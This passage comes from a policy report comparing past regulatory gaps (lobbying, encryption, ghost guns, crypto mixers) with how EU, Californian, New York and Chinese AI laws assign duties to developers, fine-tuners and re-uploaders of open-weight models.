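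Goodwin (2021), another law firm, called the change a "subtle but important win for free speech". The Bureau of Industry and Security said it made the change to reduce exporters' paperwork. It estimated how many notices the change would save but not how many publishers had never sent one, so the repeal is weak evidence about compliance. Still, officials probably would not have given up information they valued.

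### Firearms: kits, files and missing serial numbers

Federal gun law works mainly through businesses. Licensed manufacturers put a serial number on each gun, and licensed dealers check the buyer's background and record the sale. When police recover a gun, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) can use that number to trace it from the manufacturer to the first retail buyer. Federal law doesn't require a licence or a background check when someone occasionally sells a gun from a personal collection, and it generally doesn't require a serial number on a gun that someone makes at home for personal use.

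Companies used a gap between these rules to sell kits of parts that, in their view, fell just short of the legal definition of a firearm. A customer could buy a kit without a background check and finish the gun at home. Other people shared digital designs, often for free. The resulting weapons are called "ghost guns" or, officially, "privately made firearms".

Police reported 1,629 suspected ghost guns to the federal government in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, according to the Justice Department. The seven-year total was 92,702, with links to nearly 1,700 homicides. USAFacts' *Ghost guns sent to the ATF have more than tripled since 2019* reports that the government traced only about 1% of those submitted between 2017 and 2021 to their original purchasers.

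Most guns that police trace still come from licensed manufacturers. In *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces*, an article on a gun-rights group's site, Weingarten (2025) calculated that ghost guns were 3.2% of traced guns over the seven years and 5.4% in 2023. These figures cover only guns that police found, recognised and reported, and some of the early growth may come from officers learning to report ghost guns. ATF says it is difficult to know how many ghost guns are being made, because they have no identifying marks and nobody has to keep records.

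ATF tried to close the gap in 2022. The Gun Control Act of 1968 already covered weapons that someone could readily convert to fire, and the new rule extended that coverage to kits that a buyer could readily complete. Companies selling such kits had to get a licence, mark the kits with serial numbers and run background checks on buyers, like any gun dealer. An appeals court struck the rule down, but the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two in Bondi v. VanDerStok in March 2025. Because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, the majority only had to find that some kits plainly count as firearms. The Court left less complete kits and parts for later cases.

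Growth slowed around the time of the rule. Reports to ATF went from about 6,000 in 2019 to 19,273 in 2021, more than tripling in two years, and then rose by 43% in the next two. The Trace (2025), a news site that covers guns, notes that the 2023 figure was nevertheless the highest on record. In California, recoveries fell from 10,877 in 2021 to 10,098 in 2022 and 8,340 in 2023, according to figures in Campus Safety's *What Are Ghost Guns and Are They Being Used in School Shootings?*

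The federal rule may not deserve the credit for this, because it took effect only in August 2022 and California tightened its own law that same year. Guns built from earlier kits will also keep turning up for years, which would hide some of the rule's effect if it worked. ATF's data end in 2023, before the Supreme Court ruled, so they can't show what the decision changed.

The rule could work only because companies were selling through the gap. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* says that the ghost guns police first identified were typically pistols built from kits. A kit has a seller with a bank account, but a design file may have no seller. In 2013 the State Department ordered a group called Defense Distributed to remove its pistol files from the internet, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. Since 2020, export rules have covered the posting of certain ready-to-use gun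 files even when the poster charges nothing. The government can now pursue someone who posts one of these files, but the rules don't remove the copies people downloaded in 2013.

### Cryptocurrency mixers: code without an operator

US law requires businesses that transmit money for customers to register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), identify those customers and report suspicious transactions. A mixer hides the origin of cryptocurrency by pooling many people's coins. In 2019 guidance, FinCEN treated someone who runs a mixing service as a money transmitter, but not someone who only supplies mixing software. An AI rule that drew the same line would cover a company that sells access to a model but not one that publishes its weights.

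Prosecutors can use ordinary law when a mixer has an operator. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports. Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts, was harder to deal with. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain.

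A Tornado Cash user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and keeps a secret code. To withdraw the same amount to a new address later, the user proves mathematically that they know a valid code, without revealing which deposit it belongs to. Every deposit in a pool is the same size, so an observer can't match withdrawals to deposits by amount. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change the pools, and after that nobody could alter them or switch them off.

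In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash. It alleged that users had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers, according to Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*. Since there was no intermediary to do the reporting, the Treasury in effect put the burden on users, who now risked penalties for interacting with the mixer's smart contracts.

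Many users left. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) followed deposits and withdrawals on three blockchains and found that they fell by more than 90% within a month. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, looked only at Ethereum and found that transaction volume fell by about 72%.

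The two papers disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that deposits rose above their pre-sanctions level in every pool except the one for the largest amounts. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools together lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept declining. The findings may differ partly because the combined figure includes the pool for the largest amounts, which holds most of the ether.

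The sanctions drove away most of the traffic, but a great deal of money seems to have stayed in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues' own totals are hard to reconcile with a lasting collapse. Up to June 2025, they count 40,088 deposits of 100 ether and 38,794 withdrawals, which leaves 129,400 ether in that pool. The three smaller pools bring the total to about 148,000, compared with a little over 200,000 before the sanctions. Either the pools partly refilled or the earlier loss was smaller than the paper reports.

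The figures also don't show that people stopped mixing. Cristodaro and colleagues counted only the official contracts and left out clones, so a user who moved to a copy of Tornado Cash would look the same as one who quit. To tell whether users moved or quit, researchers would need to track other mixers over the same period.

The system also depended on fewer people than its design suggested. Specialised firms called builders assemble most of the batches of transactions that go onto Ethereum's ledger. For a year, most of them kept including Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues found that some large builders stopped after a district court sided with the Treasury in August 2023. Two builders then produced over half of the batches that still included such transactions. Those batches earned lower fees, so the researchers think the remaining builders acted on principle.

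The government lost on appeal. *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024), the Fifth Circuit's opinion, held that the sanctions statute lets the government block only property, and that the unchangeable contracts are not the "property" of any foreign person because nobody can own or control them. The lower court had compared the contracts to vending machines. The appeals court answered that a vending machine has an owner, as Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains. Willett invited Congress to update the law if it wanted to cover such software.

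The Treasury did not appeal, and removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025. Activity hardly recovered in the three months that Cristodaro and colleagues could observe. One reason may be that a mixer hides each user's deposits among everyone else's, so every user who leaves makes the service worse for the rest.

Prosecutors meanwhile pursued the developers. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. Roman Semenov, whom US prosecutors charged alongside Storm, had not stood trial.

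FinCEN makes an exception for people who supply software, but on the charge that led to Storm's conviction, prosecutors argued that he was running a business around the code. Only the pools ran themselves. Tornado Cash also had a website and a register of relayers, third parties who submitted withdrawals for a fee. Most of these transactions also generated a payment to holders of Tornado Cash's own token who had locked it up to vote. The case would have been harder to bring if Storm had only published the pools.

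The Treasury had also proposed to work through the intermediaries it could still reach. One proposal would have made financial institutions keep records of and report certain transactions with wallets that people hold themselves, and the other would have imposed a special measure on mixing. FinCEN (2026) withdrew both in October as part of the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda, so neither will show how well reporting by intermediaries works.

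### The five cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Uncovered route | Measured scale | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Pay, more than one contact and 20% of the time spent on a client | Staying below 20% | 34% of a 2012 sample unregistered, not all of them covered | Stricter reporting and penalties, 2007 | Active registered lobbyists fell by a sixth while real spending held steady |
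| Influencer payments | A fee for placing a federal political advert | Paying the influencer instead | No total; 21 of 60 influencers showed interest in a secret deal | Disclosure rules in four states | Undisclosed posts in California, and mild enforcement |
| Encryption | Export, including free posting | Printed code and foreign software | 805 foreign products in 1999 | An email in place of a licence, 2000 | Repealed for most published code in 2021 |
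| Firearms | Dealing in or manufacturing guns as a business | Kits, private sales and shared files | 27,490 ghost guns reported in 2023 | A rule covering kits, 2022 | Upheld in 2025; slower growth, cause unclear |
| Mixers | Transmitting customers' money | Self-running code | About 6,000 Ethereum transactions a week before sanctions | Sanctions, 2022 | Traffic fell by 72% to over 90%; the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025 |

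The scale column can't be used to rank the gaps, because its entries measure different things, from a sample of people to a count of seized guns. The repairs are easier to compare. Extending a rule made most sense where a business was already operating in the gap, as kit sellers were. Where there was only an author and a file, the government could ask very little of the author, as with encryption, or threaten the users, as with Tornado Cash.

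None of the five cases shows a disclosure duty that carried over from one copy of a file to the next. The encryption email requirement came closest to covering free distribution, and it worked by identifying the person who first published the code.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Model weights are as easy to copy as any of these files, and their developer can no more recall them than Tornado Cash's developers could close its pools. But very few organisations can afford to train a capable base model, the general-purpose kind that others then adapt, whereas anyone with the right training can write an encryption program and thousands of people have finished a gun kit. Organisations that release a base model usually announce it, since they want people to use it.

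This weakens the lobbying lesson most. The 20% test failed partly because outsiders could not see how lobbyists spent their hours, but a regulator can see that a company has published a model. The Tornado Cash lesson, that there may be nobody to hold responsible, is also weaker at the moment of release. A developer with a name, staff and paying customers can run tests and write documents before publishing, even if it can do nothing about the copies afterwards.

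It also changes what a notice would be for. The encryption email told officials where to find programs they might never have heard of. For a well-known base model, that address is on the company's website. A disclosure duty would have to require information that outsiders can't look up, such as what the developer trained the model on or how it performed in safety tests. Producing that information takes far more work than sending an email. The old notice requirement therefore shows that a duty can apply to free publication, but not that a demanding duty would be easy to meet or popular.

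The problem of foreign supply remains almost unchanged. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published models with cutting-edge performance, and no American rule on American developers would have stopped it. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that controls on open models would be porous and would require developers to check who their users are, which would defeat the purpose of open release. The Biden administration's controls on exporting weights covered only closed models. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, describes existing US controls on AI software as narrow and aimed at closed weights, and thinks many broader controls would not work.

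These arguments against restricting who may have a model apply less to disclosure rules. A foreign developer might well fill in a form to win American business customers, but one that gives its weights away and wants nothing from the United States has no such reason to do so.

The fall in Tornado Cash's traffic is a poor guide to what would happen if a government threatened people who use a particular model. A mixer gets worse as its users leave, but a model on a home computer works just as well if everyone else deletes theirs. Using Tornado Cash also leaves an entry on a public ledger, which is how researchers could measure the decline. Someone who generates pictures at home leaves no such record, so the threat would be weaker and its effect much harder to measure.

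Unlike base models, fine-tunes have many makers. Just Security puts the number of models built on Meta's Llama series at 100,000 or more, and hobbyists make add-ons for image models at home. The ghost-gun comparison fits harms from these smaller models well. In both cases, individuals do the last step privately, using parts from larger suppliers, and authorities see the result only when it turns up. A rule could require base developers to document what they release, but it would not reveal who made an add-on.

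Even for base models, the advantage of having few developers to watch depends on training staying expensive and on developers being the ones who release the weights, and either could change. DeepSeek drew attention partly because it needed less computing power than people expected, and cheaper training would let more organisations, including less conspicuous ones, publish capable models. Weights can also get out without the developer releasing them. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on 4chan. Meta had not decided to publish them, so a duty that begins with that decision would not have applied.

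## Which AI laws depend on commercial provision?

None of the main AI laws applies only to people who charge money. The EU's AI Act applies only to commercial activity, but that can include a company giving a model away. California and New York regulate developers who use very large amounts of computation, whatever they charge for the result. China's rules apply when someone offers a service to the public.

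A large company that publishes a very large model for free already has duties in Europe and California, and will have them in New York from January 1, 2027. Hobbyists and people who re-upload models mostly have none. Small developers have few, and foreign developers may have duties that are hard to enforce.

### Commercial activity in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places a set of duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the definitions. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it "in the course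 of a commercial activity", with or without payment.

The Commission counts a model's first upload to a public repository as placing it on the market, just like the launch of a paid online service. The provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the company that runs the repository. A developer outside the EU, such as a Chinese or American laboratory, is also a provider if it offers a model in the EU.

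An upload by a hobbyist is harder to classify. The Commission's list of examples doesn't repeat the words "commercial activity", but the guidelines say to interpret the list in line with the definitions and the Blue Guide, the EU's handbook on product law. British government guidance on another EU product law, *EU Regulation 2023/988 on General Product Safety*, describes the usual test, which depends on how regularly someone supplies products, what the products are like and what the supplier intends. Occasional supplies by hobbyists and charities are in principle not commercial.

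The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software security, is more explicit. According to inno3's *Open Source and AI*, one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) states that merely publishing software in a public repository is not a commercial activity. inno3 still sees grey areas, such as sponsorship and indirect payment.

Under these tests, Black Forest Labs is clearly acting commercially when it publishes FLUX weights, because it sells access to the same family of models. The person behind wikeeyang's fine-tune may or may not be acting commercially, depending on how often they release models and why.

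Universities and non-profit laboratories are the hardest to classify. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a research collaborative or consortium can be a provider, which suggests that a provider need not be a business. But a footnote describes some smaller models from academic groups and research non-profits as unrepresentative of what the Act should cover, because non-commercial actors had trained them purely for research. A non-profit that regularly publishes models for companies to build on would probably be unwise to rely on that footnote. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

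A model must also be general enough to count. The Commission's main indicator is whether the developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and whether it can generate language, or pictures or video from text. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A language model with 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 29 times the threshold. The indicator can be wrong in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much computation went into it, and an unusually capable model below the threshold can be.

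### What an open licence removes

The Act treats open-source systems more generously than open-source models. A system is what people use, such as a chatbot or a photo editor, and usually contains a model. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act does not apply to a system under a free and open-source licence unless it is high-risk, falls under the Act's prohibited practices, or has transparency duties under Article 50. An open-source program that sorts holiday photographs is therefore outside the Act, but one that ranks job applicants is covered because the Act classes recruitment as high-risk. An open-source picture generator is not fully excluded either, since Article 50 requires machine-readable marks on generated content.

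An open licence removes only some of the duties on providers of general-purpose models. Providers normally have to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The European Commission says a qualifying open-source provider doesn't have to supply the documentation for regulators or the information for companies, or appoint a representative, but still needs the copyright policy and the training summary.

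The exemption is fairly sensible, because a separate file for the regulator adds less when anyone can inspect a model's weights, architecture and instructions. But the weights do not show what the developer trained the model on or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties on those points still apply.

To qualify, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a separate agreement once a service has a certain number of users. The Llama 3.2 licence doesn't qualify because it sets such a threshold, even though very few companies have enough users to reach it. Developers may still require credit, and may forbid dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate.

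Black Forest Labs releases the 4B version of FLUX.2 klein under the Apache 2.0 licence, which meets this test. The models it offers under its non-commercial licence do not. If all of them count as general-purpose models, the company has less paperwork for the more openly licensed 4B model than for the others.

Free distribution must also not be a way of making people pay. The Commission calls this monetisation, and its examples go beyond charging for a download:

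- The developer lets academics use the model for free but charges businesses, or charges anyone above a certain scale.
- Users have to buy support or training to get access.
- The model is available only on the developer's own site, and visitors must pay or see paid advertisements.
- Users have to hand over personal data, unless the developer needs it strictly for security and makes no money from it.

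FLUX 3 Image Klein, which larger companies have to pay to use, would fail the first of these. A download form that collects email addresses for marketing could also disqualify a developer from the exemption.

A laboratory can sell hosting, support or a premium version and keep the Act's partial exemption, provided that anyone can still take the free model and use it without buying anything. The Act therefore has two commercial tests, and a laboratory can meet one without the other. Selling hosting is good evidence that a release is part of a commercial activity, which makes the laboratory a provider. But because nobody has to buy the hosting, the sales do not count as monetisation, which would end the exemption.

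### Why the exemption ends for the largest models

The Act presumes that a model presents "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. At roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would exceed this threshold, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has similar capabilities or impact. Even if a systemic-risk model has an open licence, its provider must write the documentation that other open models are exempt from, notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

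The exemption is based on the idea that publishing a model makes it transparent, and transparency does not stop a capable model from causing harm. Outsiders can examine published weights for dangerous abilities, but by then other people have the weights too. A developer also cannot avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the European Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that the model has none. This seems right for an open-weight model, since people who download it can try to remove the safeguards.

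Some of the duties fit closed models better than open ones. Protecting weights from theft, for example, matters very little once they have been published. But the duty to report serious incidents could cover a case like the LLaMA leak of 2023, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, regards the theft of model weights as a serious incident. A provider of a systemic-risk model would therefore have to report it. LLaMA itself was too small for the presumption of systemic risk to apply.

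These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but models already on the EU market by then, such as the first FLUX model, have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It had promised to enforce full compliance from that date, including with fines, but its guidelines also describe a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" that begins with informal contact. The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, which is too short a time to show how strict it will be with developers of open-weight models.

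### The 2026 amendments and sexual deepfakes

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists later deadlines for many high-risk systems, new prohibitions, wider permission to use sensitive data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. The high-risk deadlines move to 2027 and 2028. Until then, the exception for high-risk systems, which keeps the free recruitment program within the Act, will have little practical effect in many cases. The Article 50 deadlines moved less. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that generators already on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to start marking their output, while newer ones had to mark it from the start.

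The new prohibitions matter more for open releases because they are on the Act's list of prohibited practices, and an open-source licence gives no protection from those. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and have applied since December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

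According to the recitals of the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to make such material, or by offering, without reasonable safeguards, a system that can foreseeably and repeatably make it. Suitable safeguards include removing material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering requests or results.

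A company that publishes an image model can clean its training data and train the model to refuse, but it cannot filter the images people generate on their own computers. The regulation partly allows for this. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but only ones that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the recitals give open-source release as an example. The provider is presumably not expected to recall copies it cannot find.

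Providers must also anticipate people getting around the safeguards "without significant technical modification". Training a LoRA of a particular person takes a hobbyist only minutes, and the regulation does not settle whether this counts as a significant modification. That is probably the most important open question about how the ban applies to image models. If regulators decide that it does count, the base model's developer is responsible for much less. If they regard it as an ordinary use of a model published for fine-tuning, the developer may need stronger safeguards before release.

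The hobbyist's own position is also uncertain. The ban applies to providers when they place a system on the market or put it into service. Someone who occasionally posts a LoRA for free may not be placing it on the market, and an add-on file may not be a complete AI system. The ban also covers deployers who use a system to make such material, but the original Act's definition of a deployer excludes someone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Criminal law, which the amending regulation leaves in place, can still apply to that person.

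Under the amendments, the AI Office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from another company in the same group. If an unrelated company downloads the weights and builds a product on them, national authorities will usually supervise that product. One regulator could therefore supervise an open model while many others supervise the products built on it.

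### California and New York count computation and revenue

California's law does not require commercial activity. It applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the text on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 53*, 2025). This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The 400-billion-parameter model would be well below it, but a model with 2 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 2.4 × 10^26 operations and be covered. The governor signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

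A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it "deploys" a new model. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other programs. This clearly includes publishing weights, because people who download weights can copy and modify them, while customers who rent access to a closed model can do much less of either. Another provision requires large developers to explain how they secure their "unreleased" weights, which suggests that the legislature was not thinking only of closed models.

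The basic transparency report only has to give the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. For a well-known open model, most of this is already on the download page.

The more demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In their transparency reports, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

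The revenue test includes affiliates, so a big company cannot avoid it by putting its model in a small subsidiary. But the test also makes part of the law depend on commerce. A laboratory that is funded by investors or donations and gives its models away could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and still have little revenue. It would have to publish the basic report and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. However, the law provides civil penalties only for large developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties could not be fined under it.

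California's law is also weaker than the EU's on leaks. A developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. If an approved evaluator then put the weights online, the developer would have to report the leak only if it led to death, injury or another of the serious harms the law lists. In the EU, the provider of such a model would have to report the theft even if no harm followed.

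New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, uses the same definitions as California's law, so publishing weights counts as deploying, and the thresholds are 10^26 operations and $500 million. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). Penalties for large developers go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whereas California's limit is $1 million for each violation.

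The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adds a register similar to the ones for lobbyists. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its names, addresses, main owners and contact people. It must renew the statement every two years and help pay for the scheme. A frontier-scale training run and $500 million in revenue are much harder to hide than the hours someone spends lobbying.

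New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A model that anyone can download is presumably available to New Yorkers, so the law's wording would cover a foreign developer that released one. The law's definition of a person includes associations, nongovernmental organisations and groups of people acting together, so a volunteer collective could be a frontier developer if it had enough computing power. The law exempts universities in New York for academic research.

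An earlier version of the bill would have covered more open models. According to Willkie (2025), it included models distilled from a frontier model (trained to imitate it) if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The final definition has no such clause. A developer that distils a frontier model into a smaller one and publishes the result may now fall below the threshold, unless it also trained the original.

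Both state laws may face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws he considered excessive, and possible measures included lawsuits. The New York legislature's final version was closer to California's law than the original bill was, but Davis Polk thought it was still unclear how federal policy would affect either state.

### China regulates services to the public

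China's main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) applies them to services that use generative AI to produce text, pictures, audio, video or other content for the public within China. The rules cover free services as well as paid ones, and they have no size threshold.

PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) notes that an earlier draft of the measures covered those who develop generative AI products as well as those who use them to serve the public. The final version removed the word "develops" and narrowed the rules from direct and indirect services to direct ones. It also added an exception for institutions that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

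Under this wording, publishing weights is not in itself a service that generates content. DeepSeek has to follow the measures when it offers its chatbot to people in China, but apparently not merely because it puts a model's weights online. If another Chinese company downloads those weights and builds a public chatbot on them, that company provides the service and must follow the measures. Someone who runs the model privately at home provides no service. Regulators may apply the measures more broadly in practice, and a developer that serves the Chinese public has other reasons to stay on good terms with them.

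This trigger suits open models in one respect, because the duty falls on whoever runs the service that reaches the public. The regulator needs to find only that operator, however many people have modified or copied the model beforehand. However, the rules do not cover private use, or people abroad who download a Chinese model.

### Five releases compared

Suppose a large firm with revenue above $500 million trains the 2-trillion-parameter model, and a small laboratory trains the 32-billion-parameter one and releases it under a true open-source licence. Both offer their models to people in all four jurisdictions. A hobbyist then fine-tunes the laboratory's model and posts the result for free, and an anonymous account re-uploads an unchanged copy of the original. The table shows who has duties under the rules for models and services, leaving aside criminal law and the EU's prohibitions.

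| Release | EU AI Act | California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm sells subscriptions to a closed model | All model duties, including those for systemic risk | All duties for large developers | Covered as a public service |
| Large firm publishes the same model's weights for free | The same duties, whatever the licence | The same duties, because publishing is deploying | Apparently not covered for publishing alone |
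| Small laboratory publishes weights for free and sells hosting | Copyright policy and training summary | None, because the model is below 10^26 operations | Covered for hosting that directly serves the public |
| Hobbyist posts a fine-tune of the small laboratory's model | Probably none as a model provider | None | None without a public service |
| Anonymous account re-uploads an unchanged copy | Probably none as a model provider; the laboratory keeps its duties | None | None without a public service |

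A large developer has the same duties in Europe and the two American states whether it sells access to a model or publishes the weights. If it replaced a subscription with a free download, it would lose income without avoiding those duties. The choice matters in China, where the rules do not regulate models as such.

The small laboratory has much lighter duties than the large firm, mainly because its model is smaller. It would have no duties in California even if it charged for every download. But in Europe, it would lose the partial exemption if its licence allowed only non-commercial use, and it would then have to write the documentation for regulators and for companies that build on its model.

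The hobbyist is outside the American laws because of how they count computation. A fine-tune of a frontier model might qualify as a frontier model, since the total includes the original training. But a person becomes a frontier developer only by using enough computation themselves to reach the frontier threshold. A graphics card that performs 10^14 operations a second performs about 6 × 10^19 in a week. In the EU, the Commission would normally treat the hobbyist as the provider of a new model once the fine-tuning used a third of the small laboratory's original computation, which would take the same card roughly 300 years.

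Someone who re-uploads a copy of a published model has not trained anything or made the model available for the first time, so the provider definitions do not cover them. The laboratory that first published the model must still have a training summary, which describes the copy as accurately as the original. But the summary cannot show who posted the copy or what people are doing with it.

### Small, foreign and anonymous developers

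California's SB 53 leaves out smaller developers, but the legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and could require further legislation. Starting January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, with advice from the open-source community and others.

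Whether this exclusion is a serious gap depends on the harm. The American laws address catastrophes, which they define as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An image model that puts a real person's face on a naked body can do terrible harm to that person without approaching those figures, so lowering the computation threshold to cover its maker would add a duty with little connection to the harm. The threshold matters much more if smaller models become able to help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, because a fixed number of operations could then exclude models the legislature would have wanted to cover.

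These laws cover more foreign developers than regulators can enforce them against. A laboratory in China can be a provider under the AI Act or a frontier developer under New York's law without having an office, staff or assets in either place. The EU usually requires foreign providers to appoint a local representative whom the authorities can contact, but the open-source exemption removes that duty for models without systemic risk. The exemption was meant to save volunteers and small laboratories the expense, and it also leaves the EU without a local contact for some of the foreign developers it would find hardest to reach.

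A foreign developer can also keep its model off the EU market. The European Commission accepts that a developer is not the provider if it releases a model outside the EU and clearly rules out distribution and use there. If a company then builds the model into a product for Europeans, that company becomes the provider. This is reasonable for products, because the duties fall on a business with European customers. It does much less about a person in Europe who finds the weights on another site and runs them at home, because no company has put a product on the market there and the developer can point to the exclusion in its licence.

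Dropping the commercial requirement would do little about anonymous uploaders. If the EU instead made everyone who posted a model responsible for documenting it, the people who moved Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face would have a duty, but the authorities would still have to identify them. Under the present rules, an anonymous person who published a capable new model might argue that they had not released it "under their own name". A court would probably reject that argument, but someone would first have to identify the defendant. The repository usually has the best chance of knowing who the uploader is, but the Commission does not treat it as the provider of models that others upload.

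## When does someone who fine-tunes or re-uploads a model take on legal duties?

Under the EU AI Act, hardly anyone who fine-tunes a model takes on a model provider's duties, and someone who re-uploads an unchanged copy probably never does. Fine-tuning can produce a new model under the Act, but the Act doesn't specify when the fine-tuner becomes that model's provider. The European Commission supplied a test for this in its 2025 guidelines.

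### The one-third criterion

A downstream modifier is someone who changes a model that another party developed. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, it checks whether the change took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of its own documents, roughly the length of 80 novels. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes

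6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

If the original developer used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 10^24 FLOP, about 240,000 times what the company used. Because the parameter count is the same in both calculations, a modifier in effect has to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, or about 2.4 trillion for this model.

Modifiers may not know how much compute was used to train the original model, because developers can publish weights without revealing how much text they trained on. If a modifier can't estimate the compute either, the Commission uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. The table shows how the thresholds apply to the 70-billion-parameter model, which is below the systemic-risk level.

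| | Computation (FLOP) | Further training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The company's fine-tune | 4.2 × 10^18 | 10 million |
| Threshold in the April 2025 draft | 3.3 × 10^21 | 7.9 billion |
| Substitute threshold, original figure unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion |
| One-third criterion, original figure known | 10^24 | 2.4 trillion |

The substitute threshold here is one-thirtieth of the real one. It will usually be lower, because most general-purpose models took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. A developer's secrecy therefore makes it slightly easier for others to become providers by accident, but 79 billion tokens is far more than a typical fine-tune uses.

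The draft figure comes from the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), which proposed the same fixed threshold for every model without systemic risk. The Commission later made the threshold relative, because training a bigger model on the same amount of text takes more computation. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the change raised the threshold 300-fold.

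The final guidelines also left out a draft rule that added the modifier's training compute to the original developer's. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, but the addition is less than a third of the original. The draft would have given the modifier the systemic-risk duties if they knew, or should have known, the original figure, because nobody would have assessed the model for such risks before. Under the final guidelines, the modifier apparently has no duties unless the Commission decides that the change was significant anyway.

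A modifier who becomes a provider usually has less to do than the original developer. The technical documentation need only describe the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary need only cover the added data. The safety duties for models with systemic risk still apply in full.
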